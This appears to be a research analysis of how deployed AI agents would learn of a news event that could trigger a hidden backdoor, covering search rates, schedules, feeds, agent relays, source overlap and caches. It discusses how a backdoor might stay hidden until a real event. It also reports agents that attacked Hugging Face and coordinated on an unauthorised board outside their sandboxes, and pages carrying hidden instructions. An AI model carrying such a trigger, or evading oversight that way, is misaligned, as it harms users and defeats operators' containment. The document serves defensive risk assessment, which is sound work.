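| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

The first column covers all six BBC services, so it isn't a perfect baseline for the other two, which cover only English questions. But the fall is far too large for that difference to explain. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and did barely better than random guessing.

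These questions altered details of real events, so they don't show how often a model would believe in an entirely invented one. Suzgun and colleagues also caution that the sample was small and that they designed the questions to mislead, so the scores do not represent everyday use.

### How many agents would activate

Suppose users ask 1,000 agents directly about a trigger event. If 92% of the agents search, as GPT-5 did in *Look It Up*, and 95% of those find a report, 874 agents learn of the event. If 1% of those 874 reject the report, 865 accept it. The percentages come from different tests of different models, so the total is only an illustration. Still, when people ask about a major event, routing and retrieval failures would probably keep only a small minority of agents from learning of it. Agents that nobody asks are much more likely to remain unaware.

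The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently, which the Maduro case gives reason to doubt. If a product's routing system classifies a question as needing no search, it may do the same for thousands of users who ask similar questions. One product could then have close to 865 activations and another close to none.

This also affects timing. If each request had a separate 90% chance of leading to a search, 99% of agents would have searched after two requests, so repeating the question would quickly make up for a first failure. But if the fault lies in a rule that all requests share, repeating the question doesn't help until the company changes the rule. After that, every agent on the product can find the report the next time someone asks. The fault would delay all of these agents, and it could also bring their activations closer together, because agents whose users had asked at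 different times during the day would all have been unable to find the report until the same correction.

### Whether a hidden behaviour would require belief

It is unclear whether a model would have to believe a report, or only read it, for the report to trigger a hidden behaviour. In the Maduro case, Perplexity's reply referred to "the premise of your question", so the question must have stated or implied that the invasion had taken place. The news was therefore in the model's context before any search. Users who uploaded screenshots supplied even more of it. If reading were enough, a backdoor triggered by this event could have activated in chatbots that were denying the event had happened.

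Reading a report may be enough to trigger a backdoor, because a backdoor is a response to an input, and the report remains part of the input whatever the model concludes about it. If the model replies that the report is false, that reply comes afterwards and might not prevent the hidden behaviour.

The argument that belief is necessary starts from the fact that nobody can train a model on the exact text of a future news report, so the model would have to recognise the event from whatever words journalists used. Novels, forecasts and hypothetical questions describe similar events in similar words. A backdoor that responded to all of them would probably activate long before the real event, giving developers a chance to discover it. One that stayed hidden until the event would therefore be more likely to depend on whether the model believed the event was real. But this argument only concerns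 which backdoors would escape notice, and a badly targeted one could still exist for a while before anyone found it.

The false-premise results offer a little indirect evidence that a model's stated beliefs are an unreliable guide to what it does next. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. In some cases it identified the false premise while reasoning but still chose a wrong option. A model's denial of an event would therefore be poor evidence that a backdoor had stayed inactive. But these were quiz answers from models with no known backdoor, and in other cases Claude failed to find the correct facts. A direct test would present the same report as news, as fiction and as a hoax to a model with a known backdoor. No public test of this kind has been found.

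When activations begin would also depend on whether an agent must believe a report or only read it. If reading is enough, the first alert, a rumour or a user's question could set off the behaviour. If belief is necessary, agents that see early reports might not activate until better evidence arrives. In Maduro's case, Donald Trump announced the capture and officials in both countries then confirmed it. Such a confirmation reaches most news outlets at nearly the same time. Agents that had read and doubted the story at different hours could all accept it when they next looked. Their activations would then start later than their exposures but might be closer together in time.

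## Agents that read news on a schedule, from a feed or from other agents

Many agents start work without a question from a user. The owner writes an instruction once, and a timer, an incoming message or another program starts each later run. Such an agent can learn of an event while its owner is asleep, and when it does so depends mostly on settings its maker or owner chose beforehand.

### Scheduled tasks

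A scheduled task is a saved instruction, such as "summarize this morning's news", that runs at set times. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a free account can run a task at most once a day, in a loose window such as morning or night. Eligible paid accounts can run one every hour and choose an exact time. The limit on active tasks ranges from 3 to 15, depending on the plan.

Google's Gemini Spark, an agent for subscribers to the company's Ultra plan, runs tasks at intervals from an hour to a year. Google warns in *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* that run times are approximate and that heavy traffic can delay them. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* describes how paying users can schedule tasks to run hourly, daily, on weekdays or weekly, even when their computers are asleep. Anthropic suggests using scheduled tasks to track industry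 news, and Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* suggests a custom news digest.

A scheduled task that isn't meant to gather news may never encounter any. Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks for Claude Code, its programming agent, and those that run in the cloud can start at most once an hour. By default, Anthropic limits the cloud tasks' direct network access to software registries, cloud services and common development sites. They can't open a newspaper's website directly unless the owner changes that setting or connects another service.

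### Periodic wake-ups

OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets people run an agent on their own computer with a model from any of several companies. By default, it wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. Each time, the agent checks whether anything needs its attention.

The default instruction for OpenClaw's scheduled wake-ups doesn't mention news, so not every OpenClaw agent will learn of a major event within the hour. It tells the agent to read a checklist file, if there is one, and follow it strictly. If the file exists but is effectively empty, OpenClaw skips the run. The sample checklist includes a quick scan of the owner's inboxes, where the agent might come across a news alert. If the owner adds "check the headlines" to the list, the agent checks the news every half hour.

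If those agents' timers had started at unrelated moments, the agents would see the report at times spread evenly over the 30 minutes after it became searchable, and their average wait would be 15 minutes.

### Monitors and feeds

A monitor checks a source repeatedly and starts the agent only when the source changes. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* explains how an owner can supply a short script that runs as often as every 30 seconds. The script might compare a newspaper's front page with the version from its last check and start the agent if there is a new headline. Frequent checks take little compute because the model doesn't run during them. The agent could learn of a story about half a minute after it appeared, without waiting for a search index.

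Gemini Spark has topic monitors for news, finance, sport and other subjects. Google says they have become faster but are still not ideal for time-critical tasks, and it doesn't say how often they check for updates. Many agents could start at nearly the same time if Google checks each topic once for all subscribers, but their starts would be more spread out if it checks separately for each subscriber.

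ChatGPT also has monitoring tasks, and some of its tasks start when there is activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. A newspaper can start one of these indirectly, by emailing a breaking-news alert to a user whose task runs when email arrives from that newspaper. Newspapers send these alerts to many readers at about the same time. OpenAI allows an account up to 30 event-triggered runs an hour and may group several events into one run.

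An agent whose software receives a feed directly doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled poll. OpenClaw can keep a program running that receives items from a feed and prints each as a line of text. After a quarter of a second with no new line, OpenClaw passes the collected lines to the agent. It then waits at least 30 seconds before starting another run, and holds any lines that arrive in the meantime. An idle agent could begin reading an alert within about a second of its arrival. All agents on the same feed would start reading together, except those still busy with an earlier item.

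Claude Code's cloud tasks can also receive text that another program sends to the task's web address. Anthropic labels this text as untrusted and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the saved task says to. This protects against prompt injection, but Claude still reads the text, including any news it contains.

| Channel | What starts a run | How often | News the agent would see |
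|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT task, free account | A loose time window | At most once a day | Whatever the instruction asks for |
| ChatGPT task, paid account | A set time | At most once an hour | Whatever the instruction asks for |
| ChatGPT event task | Activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | Up to 30 times an hour | Alerts and remarks in messages |
| Gemini Spark topic monitor | A development in the chosen topic | No stated interval | Stories on that topic |
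| Claude Cowork task | A set time | Hourly to weekly | Whatever the instruction asks for |
| OpenClaw wake-up | A timer | Every 30 minutes or every hour by default | None, unless the checklist or a message leads to it |
| OpenClaw monitor | A change that a script detects | A check every 30 seconds at most | Changes on the watched page |
| OpenClaw feed | A new item | A run every 30 seconds at most | Every item that passes the owner's filter |

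### Why round times bring agents together

People tend to choose round times, and the makers' examples encourage this. Google's sample tasks run at 7:00 and 8:00, and Anthropic's runs on Mondays at 9:00. The sample "Morning brief" in OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, an older guide, runs at 7:00 and summarizes overnight updates. Nous Research, which makes another agent program, sets its sample digest of research papers for 8:00. If two owners in the same time zone copy the same example, their agents will run in the same minute, even if the owners have never coordinated.

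Suppose an earthquake closes a port at 3:20 in the morning, and 1,000 owners in one time zone have asked for a news summary at 7:00. By then the report has been online for hours, so it no longer matters that some search providers index pages faster than others, which might have separated the agents at 3:30. If all the tasks start on time, all 1,000 agents search at 7:00. If the owners had picked their times at random from the whole day, fewer than one agent a minute would have learned of the earthquake, on average.

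Restricting the hours when agents run can have the same effect, even if no job is scheduled for a round time. For example, an OpenClaw owner can limit wake-ups to between 9:00 and 22:00. Agents with this setting and a half-hourly news check would all learn of overnight events between 9:00 and 9:30. Tasks scheduled in Anthropic's desktop app run on the owner's machine, and only while the app is open and the computer is awake. These tasks would also pick up overnight news only after people had opened their laptops.

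Agents scheduled for the same local time run in waves across time zones, since 7:00 in New York comes three hours before 7:00 in Los Angeles. But some schedules ignore local time. A custom schedule for a Claude Code cloud task, for example, uses Coordinated Universal Time unless the owner specifies a zone, so owners in London and Tokyo who both enter 9:00 would get runs at the same moment.

Some agent makers stagger scheduled jobs because simultaneous runs put a heavy load on their servers. Anthropic says it does this to keep many Claude Code sessions from calling its servers at once. Within an open session, Claude Code delays each recurring task by up to half the gap between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes. A task set for every 10 minutes runs up to 5 minutes late, and a daily task set for 9:00 starts between 9:00 and 9:30. For an evenly spaced task, the delay is the same every time.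 Tasks set for every five minutes are exempt. Those runs start 15 seconds sooner, because Claude Code's temporary store of the prompt expires after five minutes and a run exactly five minutes after the last one would come too late to use it.

OpenClaw delays only jobs that repeat on the hour throughout the day, by up to five minutes. According to its older guide, jobs set for a fixed hour, such as 7:00, run exactly on time, and the current rule has the same scope. Morning summaries, which are among the jobs most likely to read the news, are therefore exempt.

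Staggering the 1,000 agents from the earthquake example evenly over five minutes would reduce the peak from 1,000 exposures a minute to 200. Staggering them over 30 minutes would reduce it to about 33. This greatly reduces the load on a server, but it helps much less with containing a backdoor. If operators need six hours to notice a problem and withdraw a model, all 1,000 agents would already have been exposed in either case.

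The makers' precautions are indirect evidence that jobs cluster at round times, but they don't show how many do. ChatGPT runs free accounts' scheduled tasks within loose time windows, which could spread out their exposure to news more than any of these staggers, depending on how OpenAI assigns times within the windows.

Agents may also run less regularly than their settings suggest. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, studied agents on the social network Moltbook, most of which run on OpenClaw. Their instructions typically tell them to visit the site every four hours or more. For each of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so a perfectly regular agent would score 0. Li found that 15.3% scored below 0.5, which he treats as a sign of posting on a timer, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he attributes to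 people prompting their agents by hand.

An agent can also run on schedule and decide not to post, which would make its posts look irregular even if nobody had intervened. The figures therefore probably understate how regularly agents read the site. Still, Li's data give some reason to doubt that a large population of agents would follow its timers exactly.

### Meeting news by accident

Scheduled news summaries and monitors are deliberate checks, because someone has asked the agent to look for news. Agents can also come across news incidentally, while doing something else. An agent that opens a financial site to copy an exchange rate may also receive the day's headlines. Another might read a team member's remark about an earthquake while summarizing the team's Slack messages.

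The chance of this depends on how much the agent reads and how widely the event is reported. If a share p of the pages it opens mention the event, and the pages are independent of each other, the probability of at least one mention in k pages is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of pages mention the news, an agent that opens 20 pages has an 18% chance of seeing it, and one that opens 100 has a 63% chance. The 1% is an assumption, and the share would vary greatly with the task; programming documentation, for example, rarely mentions earthquakes. A tool that extracts only a page's main text would also remove many headlines before the agent saw them.

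Incidental exposures would usually be more spread out over time than scheduled ones, since agents open pages at different times for different reasons. Email is an exception because one newsletter can reach thousands of agents within a short time if each processes its owner's mail as it arrives, even though none of the owners asked for news.

### How many agents can read the web

It is much harder to find out how many agents have web access than how often a given product can run. The makers' help pages list limits for each account but not the number of tasks running. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% a year earlier. That figure is a share of software products, not a count of running agents, and an agent inside an accounting program may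 have no web access.

Moltbook shows how misleading account counts can be. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. But when the site claimed 1.5 million, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated them, according to Li. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, counted 90,704 active agents in roughly the site's first three weeks and placed 93.5% of them in a low-activity group.

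There is also little evidence on how often agents use the web. The best figures are the shares of chatbot prompts that lead to a search, which vary widely between products. People wrote those prompts, so the shares may not hold for agents that run unattended. An estimate of how many agents would encounter a trigger event therefore has to assume how many agents read the web.

### From one agent to another

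An agent can learn of an event without reading any news source if another agent passes the report on. The simplest way is through shared memory, a file or database that several agents read. For example, one agent writes "port closed after earthquake" in a team's notes, and the others read it when they next open them. News can also carry over from one task to another within a single agent. When a separate OpenClaw job finishes its morning summary, by default it posts a short version to the agent's main conversation, where the news can stay in context during unrelated work.

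Moltbook offers evidence about how agents with different owners could relay news to each other. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a finding by Williams and Ferdinand that nearly all active agents on the site become connected within a day. A report could therefore pass from one agent to another through a chain of contacts, though the finding doesn't show that any report did. Agents seldom return each other's attention, so the site works more like broadcasting than conversation.

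Such a chain is slowed by the four-hour interval between each agent's visits. If agents visit at unrelated times, each waits two hours on average before it can see a new post, so a report that had to pass through three agents in turn would take about six hours on average. An hourly search would usually find a widely reported event much sooner. Relays through a site like Moltbook therefore matter more to agents that have no other source of news than to those that can search.

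A single post could reach every agent that visits Moltbook within four hours, but the site is probably too crowded for that. Li reports nearly 43,000 posts on 31 January 2026, or about 7,000 in four hours. He found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts rather than mentions, direct messages or trending content. An agent that reads only the newest few dozen posts would miss almost everything since its last visit, and would probably see news of a major event only if many agents posted about it. However, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received about 97% of all upvotes, so agents that sort by popularity might well see the same story.

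To measure how far content spreads, Yee and Koh looked for strings of two to five words that appeared in posts by at least two agents. They called each set of posts sharing a string a cascade, and found 10,323 of them. Most were small and a few were very large. According to their fitted curve, cascades above a minimum size became roughly 37 times as rare with each tenfold increase in size.

They also estimated that an agent had about a 1% chance of reusing a phrase after one exposure and a 9% chance after ten. At 1%, a story would keep spreading only if each post reached more than about 100 agents. However, their second analysis found that each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, which is hard to reconcile with a probability that rises with exposure. Two agents can also share a two-word phrase by chance, so some cascades may not involve copying.

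These results also miss agents that read a news report without repeating it, because they count only repeated phrases. The number of agents exposed could therefore be far larger than the size of the cascade. The sizes measure how far a phrase travelled but not how long it took.

People started much of what spread on Moltbook. Li traced six viral phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. He also found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments, coordinating their actions less than a second apart. The platform's intervention cut their share to 0.5%. Software built to relay text can evidently do so almost instantly, while ordinary agents on the site have to wait until their next visit.

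Relays can also form where operators don't expect them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had separate sandboxes meant to isolate them, but they communicated on a message board that nobody had authorized. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July 2026, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary under the same title. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

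That is an average of about seven a minute over the week, so a relay between agents can carry a lot of traffic. The average doesn't measure how long an agent took to read a message or what share of the agents read it. Even agents in separate sandboxes may not receive news independently, because if one agent can read the web and post to a shared board, the others can learn of an event from its message. The agents in this incident were working on similar tasks and had good reason to read each other's messages, but agents that work for unrelated owners would usually have less reason to do so.

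## How far agents draw on the same sources

Source overlap, the degree to which agents draw on the same material, has several levels. Two agents looking for the same news may use the same search engine but read different newspapers, or open the same article through different search engines.

| Level | Example | What the two agents share |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Both send their queries to Bing | The index lag |
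| Outlet | Both read Reuters, perhaps in different articles | The wait until Reuters publishes |
| Page | Both open the same article | Any mistake or hidden instruction in it |
| Event | Both read about the same earthquake, in different newspapers | The knowledge that it happened |

Two agents can both learn of a trigger event even if they overlap only at the event level. Overlap at the other levels affects how far apart in time the reports arrive and how many agents a single faulty or malicious page could mislead.

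### Who supplies the search results

Agents that run on rival companies' models can still share an index if both companies get results from the same search engine. Little is public about these arrangements. Google's Gemini can search through Google. Microsoft's Copilot uses BingBot, the crawler that also serves Bing, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which reports the Tow Center's February 2025 test of AI search tools. OpenAI has its own search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, which a spokesperson mentioned in reply to the test.

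Microsoft, OpenAI and the browser company Brave have built or are building their own web indexes, according to Tech Policy Press, which cites the record of the US government's antitrust case against Google. Anthropic's published list of subprocessors, the outside companies that process data for it, has included Brave Search since March 2025, when Claude gained web search, so Claude's searches probably use Brave's index.

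Developers without their own web index could once use the Bing Search APIs to get Bing results in their software. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it would close the APIs on 11 August and encouraged customers to move to Grounding with Bing Search, which supplies web results to agents built on its Azure cloud service. The replacement costs more, according to PPC Land (2025). Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) noted that larger customers, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo, reportedly kept their access.

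Since the closure, agents whose developers accepted the replacement have continued to draw on Bing. The other developers may have spread across several suppliers, which would reduce the overlap in agents' sources, or moved to the same one, which would increase it. We found no count of how many moved to each supplier.

Google's index may also reach more products. On 2 September 2025, a US federal court accepted antitrust remedies that cover Google's search index and the syndication of its search results, according to Digital Policy Alert. Google has to give some index data to "Qualified Competitors", companies that meet security standards and plan to compete in general search, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*. If rival products showed Google's live results, their agents would share Google's index lag. A one-off copy of index data would have much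 less effect because it would contain no later news.

Two agents that use the same model could also depend on different search indexes. Amazon offers its own web search with the OpenAI models it hosts, and independent developers can connect a model to any search tool they like.

### Which outlets the products cite

Companies seldom disclose their indexes, but chatbots usually list the pages they cite, so most research measures overlap in the outlets cited. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from a website where people put a question to two AI search models and could choose the better answer. The conversations spanned seven weeks between March and May 2025 and involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The models' answers contained 366,087 citations, of which 32,865 (9%) were to news outlets.

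Yang compared the models' news citations using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two models divide their citations among outlets in the same proportions and 0 if they cite no outlet in common. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58.

For backdoors, the scores within a company matter more than the scores between companies. If one developer's models had a backdoor, most of the affected agents might well use that developer's search and draw on nearly the same mix of outlets. The low scores between companies would help only if several companies' models had the same backdoor.

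The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press 12.2%. Two news citations picked at random from OpenAI's models have about an 8% chance of leading to the same outlet (the sum of the squares of the outlets' shares), mostly because of Reuters. For Perplexity's models, the chance is roughly 1% or less.

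Licensing agreements may explain some of these preferences, though Yang could not determine the causes. According to CJR, *Time* magazine has agreements with both OpenAI and Perplexity. It ranked fifth among the news sources of OpenAI's models but was not in Perplexity's top 20, so an agreement alone doesn't make a product cite an outlet often.

The Gini index, which researchers often use to summarise concentration, is a poor measure of overlap between agents' sources. It is 0 if every website receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one website receives nearly all of them. Yang's values for news outlets were 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity scored higher than Google even though its top 20 outlets received a smaller share of citations, because it cited many other outlets only once or twice. Such rare citations raise the index but hardly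 affect whether two agents read the same outlet.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, found a Gini index of 0.68 for citations across all the websites that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited when answering 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of the citations, and 59.1% of the websites were cited only once. Few of the top 25 were news outlets, and many were government websites.

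The study's totals also allow a rough estimate of how many pages the products share. The four products' separate counts of cited pages add up to 27,264, but the study found 26,266 different pages, so at most 998 pages, or 3.8%, appeared in the answers of more than one product. The same calculation for whole websites gives an upper limit of 48%. Products that cite the same website thus usually cite different pages on it. The true overlap between pages could be somewhat higher if the study counted two addresses for the same page as different pages, for example because a product had added a tracking code.

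Products can also share an index and still cite different websites. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's top ten results with the websites cited by four AI products for 1,000 consumer ranking requests, such as the most reliable smartphones. For each request, it measured overlap as the number of websites in both the AI answer and Google's top ten, divided by the number in either. An answer that cited five websites, all from a top ten of ten different sites, would score 50%. The average overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini, 12.6% for Claude and 15.2% for Perplexity.

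Gemini used Google Search in this test, yet its sources overlapped with Google's first page less than Claude's and Perplexity's did. Kirsten and colleagues found that even Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary results, take 53% of their websites from outside the top ten. One reason is that these products may rewrite a request into several queries and read further down the list than a person would. A shared index makes the same reports available to two agents at the same time, but doesn't determine which reports each agent reads.

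### The same question asked fifty times

Copies of a single product may also read different sources. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions, each 50 times with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States, for 60,000 responses in all. Most sets of 50 took only a few minutes, so the web had little time to change during each one.

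They compared the websites behind each pair of answers to the same question, using the same measure as Chen and colleagues. The average overlap was 85% for Perplexity, 54% for ChatGPT and 38% for Gemini. The scores aren't fully comparable, because Perplexity's score includes every source it displayed, while the other two include only cited sources.

The way each product words its queries probably explains part of the difference. Perplexity used the same query in every run in 298 of its 400 sets, whereas ChatGPT did so in only 2. An agent that words its query differently each time will get somewhat different results, even from the same index.

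Busch-Geertsema and colleagues left out questions about current events, so their scores may not hold for breaking news. Overlap could be higher there, because only a few pages report an event in its first minutes and every search that finds the event has to return one of them. Kirsten and colleagues found that the websites search products cited for trending topics were more popular than those they cited for other questions. For Gemini, the median cited website ranked about 3,300th in popularity on trending topics and about 5,100th on the rest.

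Citations probably understate how much agents' sources overlap. Suppose two agents receive the same ten search results and each cites three at random. They would share 0.9 citations on average, which looks like low overlap. But both agents had all ten headlines in context, and a headline is enough to expose an agent to the story.

### A bad page and a major event

When agents read different pages, a single bad page reaches few of them. Suppose 1,000 pages are relevant to a task, one of them contains a hidden instruction, and each agent reads five pages at random. Each agent has a 0.5% chance of opening the bad page, so about 5 in 1,000 agents would open it. If every agent read the same five pages, the instruction would usually reach none of them but occasionally reach them all.

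The same differences give almost no protection against a major event, because so many outlets report it. Suppose 30% of the relevant pages mention the event. If an agent reads five pages and each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, the chance that none does is 0.7^5, or 0.168. The agent therefore meets the event with probability

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

About 832 agents in 1,000 would come across the event, even if no two of them had opened the same page. If 10% of pages mentioned the event, 41% of agents would come across it, and if 80% did, more than 99.9% would. The share of pages mentioning a big story usually grows during its first hours, so agents that start later are more likely to see it. These figures are for agents working on a related task, such as comparing shipping prices after an earthquake has closed a port. If an agent searched for the earthquake itself, nearly every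 result would be about it.

Suzgun and colleagues took the questions for their audit from BBC articles but accepted a correct answer from any source. Grok often cited the BBC and Claude never did, yet Claude still answered about 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Some of those answers were probably guesses, but Claude must have found many of the BBC's stories in other outlets. The products also favored particular outlets in some languages. For example, Claude often cited the Indian news site Aaj Tak on Hindi questions, and GPT-4o-mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera for Arabic ones.

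Kirsten and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the news. On average, each product covered between 71% and 78% of the topics raised by any of them, even though they used very different websites. The gaps were sometimes larger on single queries, where one product left out topics that another covered, so some agents may miss a minor development despite the similar averages.

An operator who gave each agent a different set of newspapers would therefore reduce the danger from a planted page but do little about a trigger event on every front page. If few outlets reported the event, the agents' sources would matter much more, but the event would also reach fewer agents.

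### When five pages have one source

The five-page calculation treats the pages as independent, but they are often not, because newspapers reprint wire copy. Five newspapers may carry the same news agency text, and an agent that opens all five has then consulted only one source.

The Tow Center gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 articles and asked them to identify the originals. The tools sometimes cited copies instead, though these were of newspapers' own reporting rather than agency text. The *Texas Tribune* had a partnership with Perplexity, but Perplexity Pro linked to copies on other sites for three of the paper's ten excerpts. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, even though *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler. Yahoo was the second most cited news source for Perplexity's models in Yang's data, and an unknown share of those citations may lead to other publishers'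 work.

No study found so far measures how many of the news pages that agents read contain agency text, but a simple calculation shows how copying changes exposure. Suppose again that 1,000 agents read five pages each. If the pages are independent, each has its own 30% chance of mentioning the event. If every page instead reprints one agency's text, and there is a 30% chance that the agency has reported the event by the time the agents look, then either all 1,000 agents read about the event or none do.

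If two agencies each supply half the pages and each independently has a 30% chance of having reported the event, there is a 49% chance that neither has reported it and a 42% chance that exactly one has. When exactly one has, an agent misses the news only if all five of its pages come from the other agency, which happens 1 time in 32.

| Origin of the text | Average number of agents that meet the event | Chance that none do |
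|---|---|---|
| Independent pages | 832 | Almost zero |
| Two agencies | 497 | 49% |
| One agency | 300 | 70% |

Copying thus lowers the average number of exposures at a given moment but makes them happen together. The agency will almost certainly report a major event eventually. Agents that look just before its report find nothing, while nearly all those that look after the copies have spread find it. The agency's delay also delays every outlet that was waiting for its text.

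Real coverage lies between these cases. Large newspapers and broadcasters have their own reporters, but competing agencies would probably report a major event at nearly the same time, so they are less independent than in the second row. The pages also depend on the search, because a single query often selects all five, and if it is badly worded, all five may be out of date.

Wire copy also weakens the main defence against false reports, which is to check several sources. An agent that checks a claim in five newspapers may find the same error in each, because all five printed the same agency text. To confirm the claim, it would have to find out where each newspaper got it. Agents that read different newspapers are therefore less protected against an agency's mistake than against a mistake by one newspaper.

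### Languages and regions that get the news later

Some events don't spread to enough outlets for these calculations to hold. Suzgun and colleagues found that retrieval failures were concentrated on very local stories, such as incidents in a single village and statements by people with little coverage in English. An agent may have no second source for such a story, so the outlets its search tool covers matter a great deal.

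Five of the six BBC services in the audit publish in languages other than English, but nine of the ten most cited websites were primarily in English. English Wikipedia was cited most. For Hindi questions, it received 3.1% of the citations, more than any Hindi news outlet. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together received 5.4%, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet.

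Yang describes similar results from an earlier audit by Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai, who asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in several languages. Copilot favoured British and American outlets in each language.

Agents that rely on English can still do well on questions in other languages. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, agents did almost as well on French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions as on English ones, and much worse only on Hindi ones. Part of the Hindi gap arose because BBC Hindi published more stories on local affairs, transport and education, which were difficult in every language. But agents still did worse in Hindi when the researchers compared only education questions, so subject matter does not explain the whole gap.

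Products from all four companies in the study also tended to substitute an English source that gave different details when answering Hindi questions. The researchers infer that the companies share a weakness in searching across languages. If a story broke in the Hindi press, agents from several companies might all miss it until an English-language outlet picked it up. Many could then find the same English report soon after it appeared.

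The user's location seems to matter less than the choice of product. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that switching products lowered the similarity of answers, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.18, compared with less than 0.04 for switching the location between Germany and the United States. For about one question in six, however, changing the country lowered similarity by more than 0.10 on at least one product. The researchers did not test how location affects answers to questions about breaking news.

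## What caches do to the timing

Two agents that open the same newspaper's front page at the same moment can see different headlines because one may get an older copy from a cache. A cache's lifetime is how long it serves a copy before fetching the page again.

A cache with a 15-minute lifetime can delay when an agent sees the news by up to 15 minutes. It may also make agents see the news at different times, depending on whether they share the cache or each have their own.

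### The publisher's delivery network

Many large websites use a content delivery network, which is a group of servers in different cities that keep copies of pages close to readers. An agent that opens a front page may get a copy from one of them instead of from the newspaper's own server. Publishers choose how long a copy is kept and can tell the network to drop it when an editor adds a story, so copies of news pages are probably minutes old at most. No measurement found so far shows how often agents receive outdated copies.

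Agents whose requests reach the same server share its copy. If a fetch tool runs in its maker's data centre, agents with users in Lisbon and Seoul may both read the newspaper through the server nearest to that data centre.

### Cached and live search

Search providers also store pages, and a product may search only those. Defaults vary across OpenAI's products, but its Agents API and older Responses API, both for developers, use live search by default. The preview version of the Responses API's search tool ignores the setting that restricts searches to stored pages, and OpenAI treats the tool as live.

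Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, does the opposite. A January 2026 note in the code for the *Codex SDK* gives cached search as the default. Daniel Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search*, an independent guide from June 2026, describes the same default, with live search for users who give the agent full access to their computer. Vaughan also describes an "indexed" mode, new that month, in which Codex searches live but can open only pages that OpenAI's servers approve. An agent in this mode could still learn of an event from a headline in the search results.

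Two agents that run on the same OpenAI model can learn of an event at very different times because one runs in Codex and the other through the Agents API.

Some organisations can use ChatGPT to search only pages that OpenAI has already indexed or cached, not the live web. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes this version, which is for certain business, education, healthcare and government customers. OpenAI says it may update some content quickly but offers "no refresh SLA for a specific URL", meaning it doesn't promise to update any page, even a national newspaper's front page, within a set time. How often it refreshes a page depends on factors such as the site and the page's popularity.

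Offline results may also lack the time OpenAI saved the page, so an agent that finds no mention of an earthquake may be unable to tell whether its copy predates the earthquake.

### Tools that open pages

Claude Code's page-fetching tool caches each response for 15 minutes by default, and users can change this with a setting on their own machine. This suggests that each installation has its own cache, though Anthropic doesn't say so directly. Claude Code also usually passes the fetched page to a separate model call, which returns only the requested information. The response to a request for an exchange rate may therefore omit an earthquake reported on the same page, even when the cached copy is current.

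Developers who build their own agents on Claude can use a different tool, but Anthropic doesn't state how long that tool keeps results in its cache. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that cached results may not match the latest version of a page and that the caching rules may change. A newer Chinese edition of the guide, *網頁擷取工具*, documents a setting for bypassing the cache. The cache is on by default, and Anthropic recommends bypassing it only when a user explicitly asks for the latest content or the source changes quickly, because a new fetch takes longer. A news monitor qualifies because its sources change quickly, but its developer has to know about the setting and use a version of the tool from March 2026 or later.

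This cache may have caused one reported mistake. In Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), an employee of a company that resells Claude describes asking it about a new kind of table in the messaging program Slack. Claude said the limit was 101 rows, but the limit in Slack's documentation was 201. Claude linked to the correct page but repeated the old figure, even after the employee switched models and asked it to check again.

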